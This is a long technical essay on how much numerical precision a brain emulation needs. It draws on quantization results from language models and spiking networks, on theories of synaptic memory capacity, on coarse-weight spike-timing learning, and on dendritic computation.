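NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a better 4-bit result. Across 36 benchmarks, the 4-bit version of a 120-billion-parameter model kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's accuracy. This result reflects training as well as rounding, since NVIDIA trained the 4-bit version to imitate the original.

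Long outputs make rounding (quantization) more harmful. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking is a reasoning model that writes long chains of intermediate steps. In announcing it, the company said that quantization often causes substantial performance drops in such models, and that it therefore trained K2 Thinking to work with 4-bit weights.

### Training a network to work with few bits

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the network learns to work with the rounded values. In the procedure that *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes, the network processes each example using weights rounded to MXFP4. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, but a small change usually leaves the rounded value, and therefore the error, the same. The program therefore calculates the correction as if no rounding had taken place.

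Developers mostly apply this to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the experts hold over 90% of the parameters and are stored at 4.25 bits per parameter, which lets the larger model fit on one 80-gigabyte processor. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations for the later Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, uses 4 bits for the experts and 8 for the rest, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

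Some networks use even fewer bits. In the BitNet family, every weight in the main layers is −1, 0 or +1, which is log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. In the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), a two-billion-parameter model trained this way did substantially better than much larger models that other developers had rounded to the same precision after training.

Even so, not every part of a network works with three values. The *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that needed 6 bits for the layers that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. Switching to three-valued weights all at once also failed, leaving the loss, a measure of prediction error, at about 3.3. When the developers blended in the rounded weights gradually, the loss fell to about 0.91.

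Much of these models' training still used higher precision. Developers can also run the multiplications in training in 4 bits, which reduces the cost of training as well as of running the model. The table shows how much this raised the loss.

| Model | Length of training | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion tokens | FP8 | Under 1% for most of training, slightly over 1.5% at the end |
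| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| 30 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| 550 billion parameters | 20 trillion tokens | BF16, for short stretches | Under 0.4% on average |

The first row comes from NVIDIA's 2025 report. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored almost 3 points lower on coding tests, though NVIDIA thinks this gap may be noise in the evaluation.

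The second and third rows come from Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, and the last from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Training a 550-billion-parameter model twice would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA restarted the 4-bit run in BF16 from three saved points and compared results over the next 74 billion tokens. The restarted versions had already learned from trillions of tokens in 4 bits, so the comparison may understate the difference from a model trained entirely in BF16.

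The runs described as "4-bit training" were also only partly 4-bit. All of them kept about 15% of the layers in a wider format, added up the products in higher precision, and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Methods that ended up worse often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens.

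### What happened to the precision scaling laws?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict these losses. They trained 465 language models in 3 to 16 bits and found that reducing the precision of the weights had much the same effect as removing some of them. A model with N parameters and P bits per weight performs like a full-precision model with

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

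parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the model is. If γ were 2.5, for instance, a model with 8-bit weights would perform like one with 96% as many parameters, and a model with 4-bit weights like one with 80%. Activations and a model's memory of earlier tokens each contribute a similar factor. With all three at 4 bits and the same γ, the model would perform like one half its size.

Quantizing a finished model follows a different formula. If D is the number of training tokens, the increase in loss is

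δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/g)

where C, a, b and g are constants fitted to the results. Because a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Heavily trained models therefore lose more when someone rounds them afterwards. Kumar and colleagues even predicted that additional training data would eventually make the quantized model worse. They suggest that a heavily trained model packs more information into each weight, so a small change to a weight destroys more.

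If this law applied to brains, it would be reassuring. Language models often train on 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, while even a person who took in the equivalent of a million tokens every second for 80 years would get only about 2.5 per synapse. But a synapse isn't the same as a parameter, and later work has cast doubt on the law.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues followed models with up to 32 billion parameters through as many as 15 trillion tokens of training, far more than the 26 billion tokens in the earlier study. In SmolLM3, the error from quantization stayed fairly constant for about 10 trillion tokens. It then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights. In smaller experiments, models trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens had similar errors once the learning rate had fallen. The researchers conclude that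 the earlier study had mostly measured the effect of its learning-rate schedule.

Other researchers have replaced the formulas. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) found that a simpler law fits considerably better and that the original fits floating-point formats poorly. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the idea of an effective number of parameters, for models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. How well a network withstands rounding depends on how it learned as well as how much it learned, and nobody knows which learning schedule resembles the brain's.

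### Reasons to expect brains to tolerate rounding

Real neurons also combine thousands of inputs, so independent errors in the weights largely average out. The 5-bit scheme in the previous section changes each weight by at most 7%, and typically by about 4%. If a neuron had 1,000 equally strong inputs and the errors were random, the total would be off by about 0.13%.

A brain also learns with imprecise synapses, much as a network does in quantization-aware training. Synapses often fail to release transmitter, and their sizes drift even without activity, so a memory that depended on the exact strength of each one would not last long. The memories a brain keeps have probably already survived disturbances as large as moderate rounding would cause. However, rounding would change all the synapses at once, without the time for repair that drift allows.

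Redundancy is a weaker argument because it depends on how much a network has to do. In *SpikeQ*, Sun, Duan and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights and voltages of spiking networks that recognise images. With 2 bits for each, the same network design lost about 4 points of accuracy on a test with ten kinds of object and about 16 points on a test with a hundred. A brain may have many spare neurons for recognising a face but few for remembering a particular afternoon.

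### Feedback over many steps

Most layers of a language model process each token only once, so an error in a layer's output passes through a limited number of layers. In a brain, the output of a circuit returns to it again and again. The nearest artificial equivalent is a network that repeatedly applies the same layers to its own output.

In *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) studied a recursive model that solves Sudoku puzzles. The model has about 7 million parameters and uses some of its layers 336 times per puzzle.

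| Precision | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 84.1% |
| 8 bits | 84.2% |
| 4-bit weights only | 78.5% |
| 4-bit weights and activations, one scale for each whole array of numbers | 0.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations, a scale for each block | 80.1% |

With 8 bits, the difference from the full-precision network shrank at each step, but with 4 bits and one scale, the error in the answer grew. Combining several runs did not help because the errors were in the same direction each time.

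A neuron's leak also damps old errors, which is why the error from a steady bias in the earlier voltage example stopped growing at 200 times the error of one step. Networks that magnify errors, as chaotic ones do, have no such limit.

Some language models contain another kind of feedback, in which they summarise the text so far in a fixed set of numbers, called the state, and update it after each token. The computer therefore rounds the same numbers thousands of times. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, found that 8 bits worked reliably for storing the state in three models with 8 to 48 billion parameters, but errors rose substantially at 4 bits. Their method uses stochastic rounding and gives more bits to the parts of the state that fade slowly.

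Those slow parts are the most vulnerable to error. In a 27-billion-parameter model with a 6-bit state, *STEPQuant* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.80 between how long a part of the state holds information and how much error it accumulates. Slow variables in neuron models have the same problem, and the ones that store long-term memories are the slowest.

Errors do not have to build up, though, if new information replaces the old. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) found that the error in a 4-bit model's state was 13.0% after 256 tokens and 12.3% after 32,768, because each new entry partly overwrote the old errors. In a brain emulation with 0.1 ms steps, 32,768 updates would cover only 3.3 seconds of activity. Overwriting cannot limit the errors in a memory that lasts for years, because it would erase the memory too.

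In the same experiment, one number needed far more precision. Each update multiplies the state by a factor slightly below 1, and an error of 0.1% in that factor changed the state by 22%. If the factor is 0.999, for example, an error of 0.1% can lower it to 0.998, which halves the time the state lasts. Neuron models have the same weakness. A current that fades over one second keeps 0.9999 of its value in each 0.1 ms step, and FP16 rounds 0.9999 to 1, so the current would never fade. Storing 0.0001, the fraction lost in each step, avoids this.

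These studies also help check the earlier estimate of 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, which assumed that successive rounding errors are independent. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) simulated repeated updates and found that errors could become correlated at 3 to 5 bits. The output error was then 0.17 to 2.4 times what independence would predict. At 6 bits or more, the prediction was accurate to within 20%. Neurons follow different equations, but this suggests the assumption is reasonable at around 7 bits.

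If updates are too small to change a stored number, the program can also store the part lost to rounding and add it back at the next update. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) calls this error feedback. It needs another 16 bits for every number in the state, which is more than the low-precision format saves. An extra 16 bits for each of the 10^15 synapses in a human brain would take about 2,000 terabytes.

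### Errors that flip a spike

In an ordinary artificial network, a small error in a sum usually causes a small error in the output, but a spiking neuron's output either stays the same or changes by a whole spike. Sun and colleagues added errors of the same average size to a spiking network in different ways. Accuracy fell far more when the errors always pushed the voltage in the same direction than when they alternated. When the researchers plotted accuracy against the fraction of spikes the errors added or removed, all the results fell on one curve.

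They used this to choose better values for storing the voltage. If the threshold lies exactly halfway between two stored values, rounding never moves a voltage across it. With 2-bit voltages, the other methods they tried scored about 1% on the test with a hundred kinds of object, no better than guessing. Their method scored 68.6%, against 73.8% at full precision. The 2-bit methods all used the same number of bits and differed only in the spacing of the values, as with the two 24-bit formats for the fly model.

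With 4 bits for both weights and voltages, Sun and colleagues' networks lost at most 2.59 points on any of seven tests, without retraining. *PTQ4SNN* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports good accuracy at around 4 bits. But the networks in *SpikeQ* ran for only four time steps per image, so errors had little time to build up.

As in the fly model's digit test, good accuracy does not guarantee similar activity. In *Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks Beyond Accuracy*, Smith, Whitehill and Ganji (2026) trained versions of one network with 6-bit weights spread over a narrow or a wide range. The narrow-range version recognised 93.2% of the images and the wide-range version 92.6%, but the wide-range version fired almost twice as often. By one measure, its pattern of firing rates was also about three times as far from the full-precision network's as the narrow-range version's was. Smith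 and colleagues trained each version from scratch, so some of this difference may come from the training and not the rounding.

### A brain that nobody can retrain

The best results at 4 bits and below come from networks that adapted to the rounding during training. An emulation starts from a brain already shaped by experiences that nobody can repeat, so it is more like a network rounded after training (post-training quantization). For such networks, the evidence supports 8 bits much more strongly than 4.

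An engineer who rounds a finished network knows the original weights exactly and can run the original network to check the result. Someone emulating a brain would have only estimates of its weights from a scan. If each estimate were off by about 30% and rounding added an independent error of 4%, the combined error would be about 30.3%, so storing the weights with more bits would barely reduce it.

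A team might get around the lack of retraining by first running the emulation at high precision, then training a low-precision copy to imitate it, much as NVIDIA did with its 4-bit model. This would require recordings of the first emulation's activity, though not of the person's life, and a computer powerful enough to run that emulation, at least for a while. Training would best preserve what the recordings contained, so a memory that was never active during them could fade without affecting the measured error.

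An AI developer can accept any network that does its job well, and can retrain it or keep the difficult layers in 16 bits. For that purpose, 4-bit weights already work in networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. An emulation, by contrast, has to preserve one particular network, including memories that the person may recall only once in ten years. The results for artificial networks make 8 bits a sensible first choice for storing a finished brain's synaptic weights, but they don't show whether rarely recalled memories would survive at 4 bits.

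A test could come fairly close to answering that. Researchers could teach a spiking network with feedback connections thousands of separate facts, some only once, and then round its weights without retraining. After the network had run for millions of time steps, they would check each fact individually, because an average score could hide the loss of the rarest ones.

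## Does learning need more precision than running?

Eight bits may be enough to store each of a brain's synaptic weights at one moment, but an emulated person would also need to keep learning. A single experience may change a weight only slightly, so the program must track changes much smaller than the weight itself. It can do this with coarse numbers, provided it doesn't round each change to the nearest stored value.

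### Changes too small to store

A synaptic weight stored in 4 bits can take one of 16 equally spaced values, each 6.67% of the weight's range from the next. If an experience should strengthen the synapse by 0.1% of the range, the nearest stored value is still the old one, so rounding removes the change each time the experience is repeated. After 200 repetitions, the weight should have risen by 20% of the range, or three steps, but it has not changed.

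Extra bits help only if there are enough of them. With 9 bits, the change is just large enough to register, but it is rounded up to a whole step of 0.196%, so the synapse learns almost twice as fast as it should. With 12 bits, the stored change is 0.098%, which is close to correct.

Alternatively, the program can keep the 4-bit weight and add up the small changes in a second, more precise number. When the total exceeds 6.67%, after 67 experiences, the weight moves up one step. Or the program can use stochastic rounding, which gives the weight a 1.5% chance of moving up a whole step after each experience. After 200 experiences the average rise is the correct 20%, though individual synapses differ from it by about 11 percentage points. Across 1,000 synapses the average would be off by only about 0.4 points, so this method suits memories spread over many synapses.

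### The high-precision copy in machine learning

Artificial networks have the same problem during training, when each example changes the weights very little. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) introduced the standard remedy. The computer multiplies in FP16 but keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32, applies the changes to that copy, and rounds it to FP16 for the next multiplications. Updating the FP16 weights directly reduced one network's accuracy by 80% relative to the FP32 result. Most low-precision training still relies on such a copy, according to *ECO* (2026).

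Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, found that in training runs without an fp32 master copy of the weights, at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights changed nothing. BF16 loses any change smaller than 1/512 of the weight. The experiments used two models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Both had already learned general skills and were now learning a set of simulated tasks.

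| Model and learning rate | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, default | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, ten times lower | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, default | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, ten times lower | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The lower learning rate makes each change smaller, so rounding removes more of them. Even with the copy, the slower runs had not finished learning, which makes their gaps hard to compare with the others. The pattern still suggests that rounding would harm the slowest learning most in a brain emulation. Training error, the usual measure of progress, gave little sign of the damage. In the slower π0.5 runs, it fell to 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it, although the version without the copy failed at nearly every attempt and the version with it usually succeeded.

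Random rounding can replace the copy in at least some cases. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, used it to train language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters in BF16. The models predicted text slightly better than ones trained with a mixture of BF16 and FP32, and training used 30% less memory. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that random rounding brought BF16 weights close to FP32 performance. However, *M+Adam* (2026) reports that such training still converges less well or less stably than full FP32 training.

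*ECO* describes a third method, in which the program adds the rounding error from each update to the momentum, a running average of recent updates that it has to store anyway. This takes no extra memory and performs nearly as well as training with a master copy. An emulation might do something similar if its learning rule already kept a record of recent activity at each synapse. Otherwise, storing the rounding errors would take extra memory for every synapse.

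### Memory in synapses with few levels

Biological synapses may also change in random steps. Barrett and van Rossum cite experiments in which a synapse's response jumped up or down like a switch, and note that a synapse with two strengths can resist chemical noise better than one with a continuous range. Such a synapse can switch with a low probability each time an experience occurs, instead of recording every small change. Repeating the experience eventually switches many synapses.

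New memories overwrite old ones. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) reviews the theory, including a 2007 analysis by Fusi and Larry Abbott. In the standard problem, N synapses store a stream of random, unrelated memories, each of which calls for some synapses to strengthen and others to weaken. An observer who can see every synapse tries to detect one particular memory, which lasts as long as its signal exceeds the noise from the others.

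Suppose each synapse has two strengths and a new memory changes it with probability q. A fraction q of the synapses then records the memory. Each later memory erases a fraction q of those records, so after t more memories the remaining fraction is

q · (1 − q)^t ≈ q · exp(−qt)

The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly √N times this. With 10 billion synapses and q = 0.1, the ratio falls to 1 after about 92 memories. Multiplying the number of synapses by 100 raises that number only to about 115, because the lifetime grows with the logarithm of N.

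Memories last longer when synapses change more slowly, which means a smaller q. For the same 10 billion synapses, a q of about 0.00003 gives the longest lifetime, about 37,000 memories, and this maximum is proportional to √N. But each memory's signal then starts at only 2.7 times the noise, compared with 10,000 times for q = 0.1, and a weaker memory is harder to recall from an incomplete cue.

Adding more levels of synaptic strength doesn't solve the problem. According to Fusi and Abbott's analysis, synapses that pass through m levels between their limits can store at most m² times as many memories, and the total still grows only logarithmically with N. Sixteen levels would multiply capacity by at most 256. Models from the 1980s seemed to do far better, with memory lifetimes proportional to N, because they let synaptic strengths grow without limit.

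Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, recovered most of that capacity by giving each synapse hidden chemical variables as well as a strength. They compare the synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before it, and the tubes get narrower along the row. A change in the first beaker therefore spreads gradually to beakers whose levels change more slowly, and these pull the first beaker back towards its older level when new learning disturbs it.

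| Kind of synapse | Strength of a new memory grows with | Lifetime of a memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strength, changes easily | √N | log N |
| Limited strength, changes rarely | Does not grow | √N |
| Cascade (two strengths, several degrees of resistance to change) | √N | √N |
| Benna and Fusi's linked variables | √N | N / log N |

Benna and Fusi calculate that the linked variables could give a human brain with 10^14 synapses almost 10 million times the memory capacity of the √N models.

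None of the variables has to be precise. Benna and Fusi gave each one between 20 and 50 levels and moved it between levels by stochastic rounding. The slowest variables needed fewer levels, and the very slowest needed only two. Twelve variables, with the number of levels falling evenly from 35 for the fastest to 2 for the slowest, would take about 46 bits in all. On this theory, learning takes perhaps ten times as many bits per synapse as the 4 or 5 that describe its strength, spread across a dozen coarse variables.

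Nobody has shown that real synapses work like this. The calculation also assumes random memories and an observer who can see every synapse, which no brain circuit can. Something like it is still plausible, because the molecules that hold a synapse's state last only hours to months. Fusi describes one proposed solution, in which a group of molecules has two stable states, mostly active or mostly inactive, and each replacement molecule takes the majority's state.

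### Spike-timing rules with coarse weights

Researchers have tested limited precision most directly on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. In its usual form, a synapse strengthens when a spike reaches it shortly before the receiving cell fires and weakens when the spike arrives shortly after.

In *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints* (2013), Friedmann, Frémaux and colleagues simulated a version in which reward controls the changes. Five neurons received the same spikes from 250 inputs in every one-second trial and had to learn to fire at set times. The reward ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely their firing matched those times. The researchers also tried a simplified rule, suited to a neuromorphic chip, that checks only whether a synapse's record of recent spike timing has passed a threshold. The table shows the average reward at the end of 10,000 trials.

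| Weights | Original rule | Simplified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.54 | Not tested |
| 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 6 bits | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 4 bits, rounding to nearest | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 bits, random steps | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Random steps recovered about half of the reward that the original rule lost at 4 bits. To find out why they didn't recover the rest, Friedmann and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the continuous weights, and the reward fell to 0.45. The remaining loss therefore comes from noise in the updates, not from having only 16 possible values. At 6 and 8 bits, simplifying the rule changed the reward more than coarse weights did, though results varied by 0.03 to 0.05.

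Pfeil and colleagues, whose 4-bit chip adds up the effects of many spike pairs before changing a weight, also worked out how many pairs it should wait for. With fewer than about 15, some weights could never leave their current value. With more than about 200, the jumps were so large that the weights skipped some middle values. They chose 36 pairs for 4-bit weights and 12 for 8-bit weights. They tested a neuron with ten inputs that tended to fire together and ten that fired independently. The synapses from the inputs that fired together grew stronger than the others with both 4-bit and continuous weights.

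Other studies have succeeded with equally few bits by changing how synapses learn. In *An Adaptive STDP Learning Rule for Neuromorphic Systems*, a model with 4-bit weights detected a repeated spike pattern as well as one with finer weights, once the rule for weakening synapses could adapt during learning. In *A compound memristive synapse model for statistical learning through STDP*, a network learned noisy versions of handwritten digits even when each synapse had only a single random switch.

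These are small tasks, and the longest run of known length covered less than three hours of simulated time. The results show that a network can learn with coarse weights, but they give little evidence about whether it would still remember what it learned after a year of learning other things.

### What a frozen brain could not do

Most work on brain emulation avoids the problem by keeping the synapses fixed. Zanichelli and colleagues say that their survey covers only briefly plasticity and neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of neurons respond and learn. But they count changes in the brain over time among the things an emulation must capture.

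Modellers have practical reasons for leaving out long-term plasticity. The scans that show individual synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse again a week later to see how it changed. A modeller can check a fixed network against a few minutes of recorded activity, but would need months of data to check one that learns. Adding an unproven learning rule might also make a working model worse.

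A model whose long-term synaptic strengths were frozen might still recognise faces, speak and recall its childhood. It could also keep a few things in mind for a while, through continuing activity and brief changes in its synapses, but it would forget them once these faded. People with severe amnesia have a similar difficulty, but many can still acquire habits and practical skills, which the frozen model could not. The model would be enough for studying how a brain produces a sentence or a movement, but not for letting a person live on.

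### Are the learning rules the main unknown?

One argument for treating the rules of synaptic change as the main unknown is that they involve slower processes. For decades, neuroscientists have studied how neurons respond over milliseconds, and they can test their equations against recordings. Lasting changes in synaptic strength take minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks. These slower processes depend on gene activity and protein production, which simple rules such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) leave out. Such rules fit experiments that use artificial patterns of stimulation, but they may not hold for natural activity.

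One argument is that the brain's moment-to-moment activity is robust, while learning is sensitive to small chemical changes. The effects of drugs, genes and sleep seem to support this. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. A small variation in the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, may affect how people think. People also remember something less well if they lose sleep after learning it. Meanwhile, many patients who lose a large piece of brain tissue can still think and speak.

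Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition within minutes, which changes the brain's moment-to-moment activity and may explain the poor learning. The effects linked to COMT are mostly on attention and working memory, which also depend on current activity, and researchers have had trouble reproducing these effects. Sleep loss is the best example because it can come after the learning is over. But tired people also recall things badly, so an experiment has to let them recover before testing them.

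The comparison with brain injury is also uneven, because an injury removes some neurons and leaves the rest working normally, whereas a drug or gene affects cells throughout the brain. A fairer comparison would be a small change to the electrical behaviour of every neuron. General anaesthetics make such changes and abolish consciousness, and a mutation in a single type of ion channel can cause epilepsy. So moment-to-moment activity does not reliably withstand small changes either. People who take antidepressants for years usually remain recognisably themselves, which suggests that some errors in the learning rules would be tolerable.

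The complexity of synapses is a better reason for concern. Fusi notes that more than 1,000 proteins have been identified on the receiving side of excitatory synapses, and fewer than 10% of them are neurotransmitter receptors. Many of the others probably regulate the synapse, and we can learn little about them from a scan of its shape. The weights and neuron models are more urgent problems for an emulation that runs for a few minutes, but the learning rules may well be the largest unknown if it has to run for months.

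### Wrong numbers and wrong rules

Errors in a stored number and errors in the learning rule build up differently. Suppose a synapse strengthens five times and weakens five times a day, each time by 0.1% of its range. Over 180 days, the 900 increases and 900 decreases should cancel. The table compares the effect of rounding this synapse's stored strength with the effect of a rule that makes every increase 10% too large.

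| Source of error | Error in one weight after 180 days | Error in the average of 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, stochastic rounding | About 7% of the range | About 0.2% |
| 16 bits, stochastic rounding | About 0.03% | About 0.001% |
| Exact numbers, increases 10% too large | 9% | 9% |

The rounding errors point in random directions, so they largely cancel across synapses and would only double over four times as many days. The faulty rule pushes every synapse the same way, so its error would quadruple. Switching from 8 to 16 bits nearly eliminates the rounding errors but doesn't reduce the error from the faulty rule.

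Pfeil and colleagues warn that rounding weights to the nearest value can greatly exaggerate a slight imbalance between strengthening and weakening in the learning rule. Suppose that the correct increase is 0.21% of the range and the correct decrease is 0.19%. Half a step in an 8-bit weight is 0.196% of the range, so every increase rounds up to a full step and every decrease rounds to zero. At five increases a day, the weight would climb from zero to its maximum in 51 days.

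The effect of an error in a learning rule depends on the kind of error. *Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity* (van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett, 2012) compared synapses that become harder to strengthen as they grow with synapses that change by the same amount until they reach a limit. The first kind did about 18% better on several measures of memory. Benna and Fusi's model tolerated large errors in the sizes of its beakers and tubes, but its memory collapsed when strengthening and weakening were out of balance.

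## How much of a neuron's branching structure must be modelled?

Most of the calculations so far treat a neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on branching dendrites, where inputs can affect one another before they reach the soma. A model without branches needs much less computation, but it responds wrongly to some patterns of input. The most detailed models divide each cell into hundreds or thousands of compartments. Attempts to simplify them suggest that between ten and a few hundred compartments can reproduce most of what such a cell does, but these tests leave out learning.

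### What a dendrite does to its inputs

A dendrite works like a leaky cable. Current that enters at a synapse spreads along it, and some escapes through the membrane, so the voltage change is smaller and slower by the time it reaches the soma. For a steady input to a long, unbranched dendrite, the change at a distance x from the synapse is

V(x) = V₀ · exp(−x/λ)

where V₀ is the change at the synapse and λ, the length constant, depends on how thick and how leaky the dendrite is. A synapse 1.8 length constants from the soma loses about five sixths of its effect on the way, so a change of 6 mV at the synapse becomes 1 mV at the soma.

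A point neuron can imitate this by giving distant synapses smaller weights and slower currents. Wybo, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses*, worked out when such a substitution is accurate. If a modeller moves a synapse from a branch to a point nearer the soma, its strength should be multiplied by

1 / (1 + Δz · g)

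Here g is the synapse's average conductance (how easily current flows through it), and Δz is the difference in input resistance (the voltage produced per unit of current) between the two places. The correction works if the conductance stays near its average, but it can fail when a synapse on a thin branch opens strongly and briefly.

Local spikes are harder to imitate. Many excitatory synapses have two types of receptor. AMPA receptors let current in whenever neurotransmitter binds to them, but a magnesium ion blocks most NMDA receptors until the local voltage rises. In Wybo and colleagues' model, the unblocked fraction at a voltage of v millivolts is

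1 / (1 + 0.3 · exp(−0.1v))

This is 0.3% at −70 mV, 6% at −40 mV and 31% at −20 mV. A rise in voltage lets in more current, which raises the voltage further. If enough neighbouring synapses are active at the same time, this feedback produces a spike that stays largely within the branch. Sodium and calcium channels in the dendrite can also produce local spikes.

### The same four inputs in two arrangements

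Suppose a neuron fires when its soma reaches 20 mV above rest, and existing inputs are holding the soma at 14 mV above rest. Four more synapses then become active at once. Each raises the voltage of its branch by 6 mV and that of the soma by 1 mV. A branch that rises by 20 mV or more produces a local spike of 50 mV, a sixth of which reaches the soma.

| | One input on each of four branches | All four inputs on one branch |
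|---|---|---|
| Rise in each active branch | 6 mV | 24 mV |
| Local spike | No | Yes, 50 mV |
| Rise at the soma | 4 × 1 = 4 mV | 50/6 ≈ 8.3 mV |
| Soma voltage above rest | 18 mV | 22.3 mV |
| Does the cell fire? | No | Yes |

A point neuron with four weights of 1 mV would reach 18 mV in both cases and not fire. Increasing the weights would not help, because the cell would then fire in both cases. A model with five compartments, one for the soma and one for each branch, would get both cases right.

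The inputs must also arrive close together in time. NMDA currents last for tens of milliseconds, so the inputs need not be exactly simultaneous, but the branch would not spike if they arrived a second apart. In a dendrite without local spikes, clustering inputs reduces their combined effect. As the branch's voltage rises, less current flows through each open synapse, so four neighbouring inputs add up to less than 24 mV.

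### Evidence that single neurons are complex

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues described a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex, as a small two-layer network. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains, the branches form the first layer and the soma the second. In symbols,

output = g(Σⱼ aⱼ · s(xⱼ))

where xⱼ is the total input to branch j, s is an S-shaped curve, aⱼ is the branch's influence on the soma, and g is the soma's own response. The S-shaped curve makes a branch respond weakly to one input and strongly to several, as in the worked example. Early studies of this kind tried to predict a detailed model's average firing rate, which is easier than predicting individual spikes.

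Some human dendrites do not fit this description, because their response can shrink as input gets stronger. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found a type of calcium spike that was largest when the stimulus just reached threshold and smaller for stronger stimuli. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, compare these recordings with those of a second group, which also found that human dendrites can produce or carry spikes.

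With spikes like these, a single branch could compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both. For example, each input alone might trigger a 50 mV spike, while the two together trigger one of only 15 mV. A point neuron that adds up excitatory inputs cannot do this, because two inputs always have more effect than one. To reproduce this behaviour, a modeller would need to add the right calcium channel to the branch's compartment, but not necessarily more compartments.

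Nobody has shown that human brains use this ability. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* notes that the tissue came from people with epilepsy or tumours and that the evidence for "exclusive or" came from computer models. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, a simulated dendrite's response rose and then fell as input grew stronger, but only if the dendrite had these calcium channels. In a news item republished by ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, Matthew Larkum, who worked on the original recordings, said that researchers still lacked information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

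The best-known measurement of a single neuron's complexity is in Beniaguev, Segev and London's *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). They started with a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They sent it random spikes, about as many as it would get from 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory synapses, and recorded its output. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, from the recent input alone, the soma's voltage and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

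| Neuron to imitate | Network that imitated it well | Accuracy for spikes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell with AMPA receptors only | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 cell with AMPA and NMDA receptors | Seven hidden layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |

Without NMDA receptors, the neuron could be imitated by a much shallower network. A network with only four hidden units could imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, so the difficulty arises when many such branches interact. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the required depth at five to eight layers, but *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that accuracy had almost stopped improving at four layers.

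The accuracy score is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. A network can score 0.99 and still produce many false alarms, because the cell fired only about once a second and so almost every millisecond was silent. At the threshold Beniaguev and colleagues used to turn ratings into spikes, the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, which is about two false alarms for every real spike. A prediction that is 1 ms early or late also counts as a false alarm, so this ratio makes the network's output look worse than it is. An emulation that had to reproduce individual spikes might still need a closer imitation of the cell.

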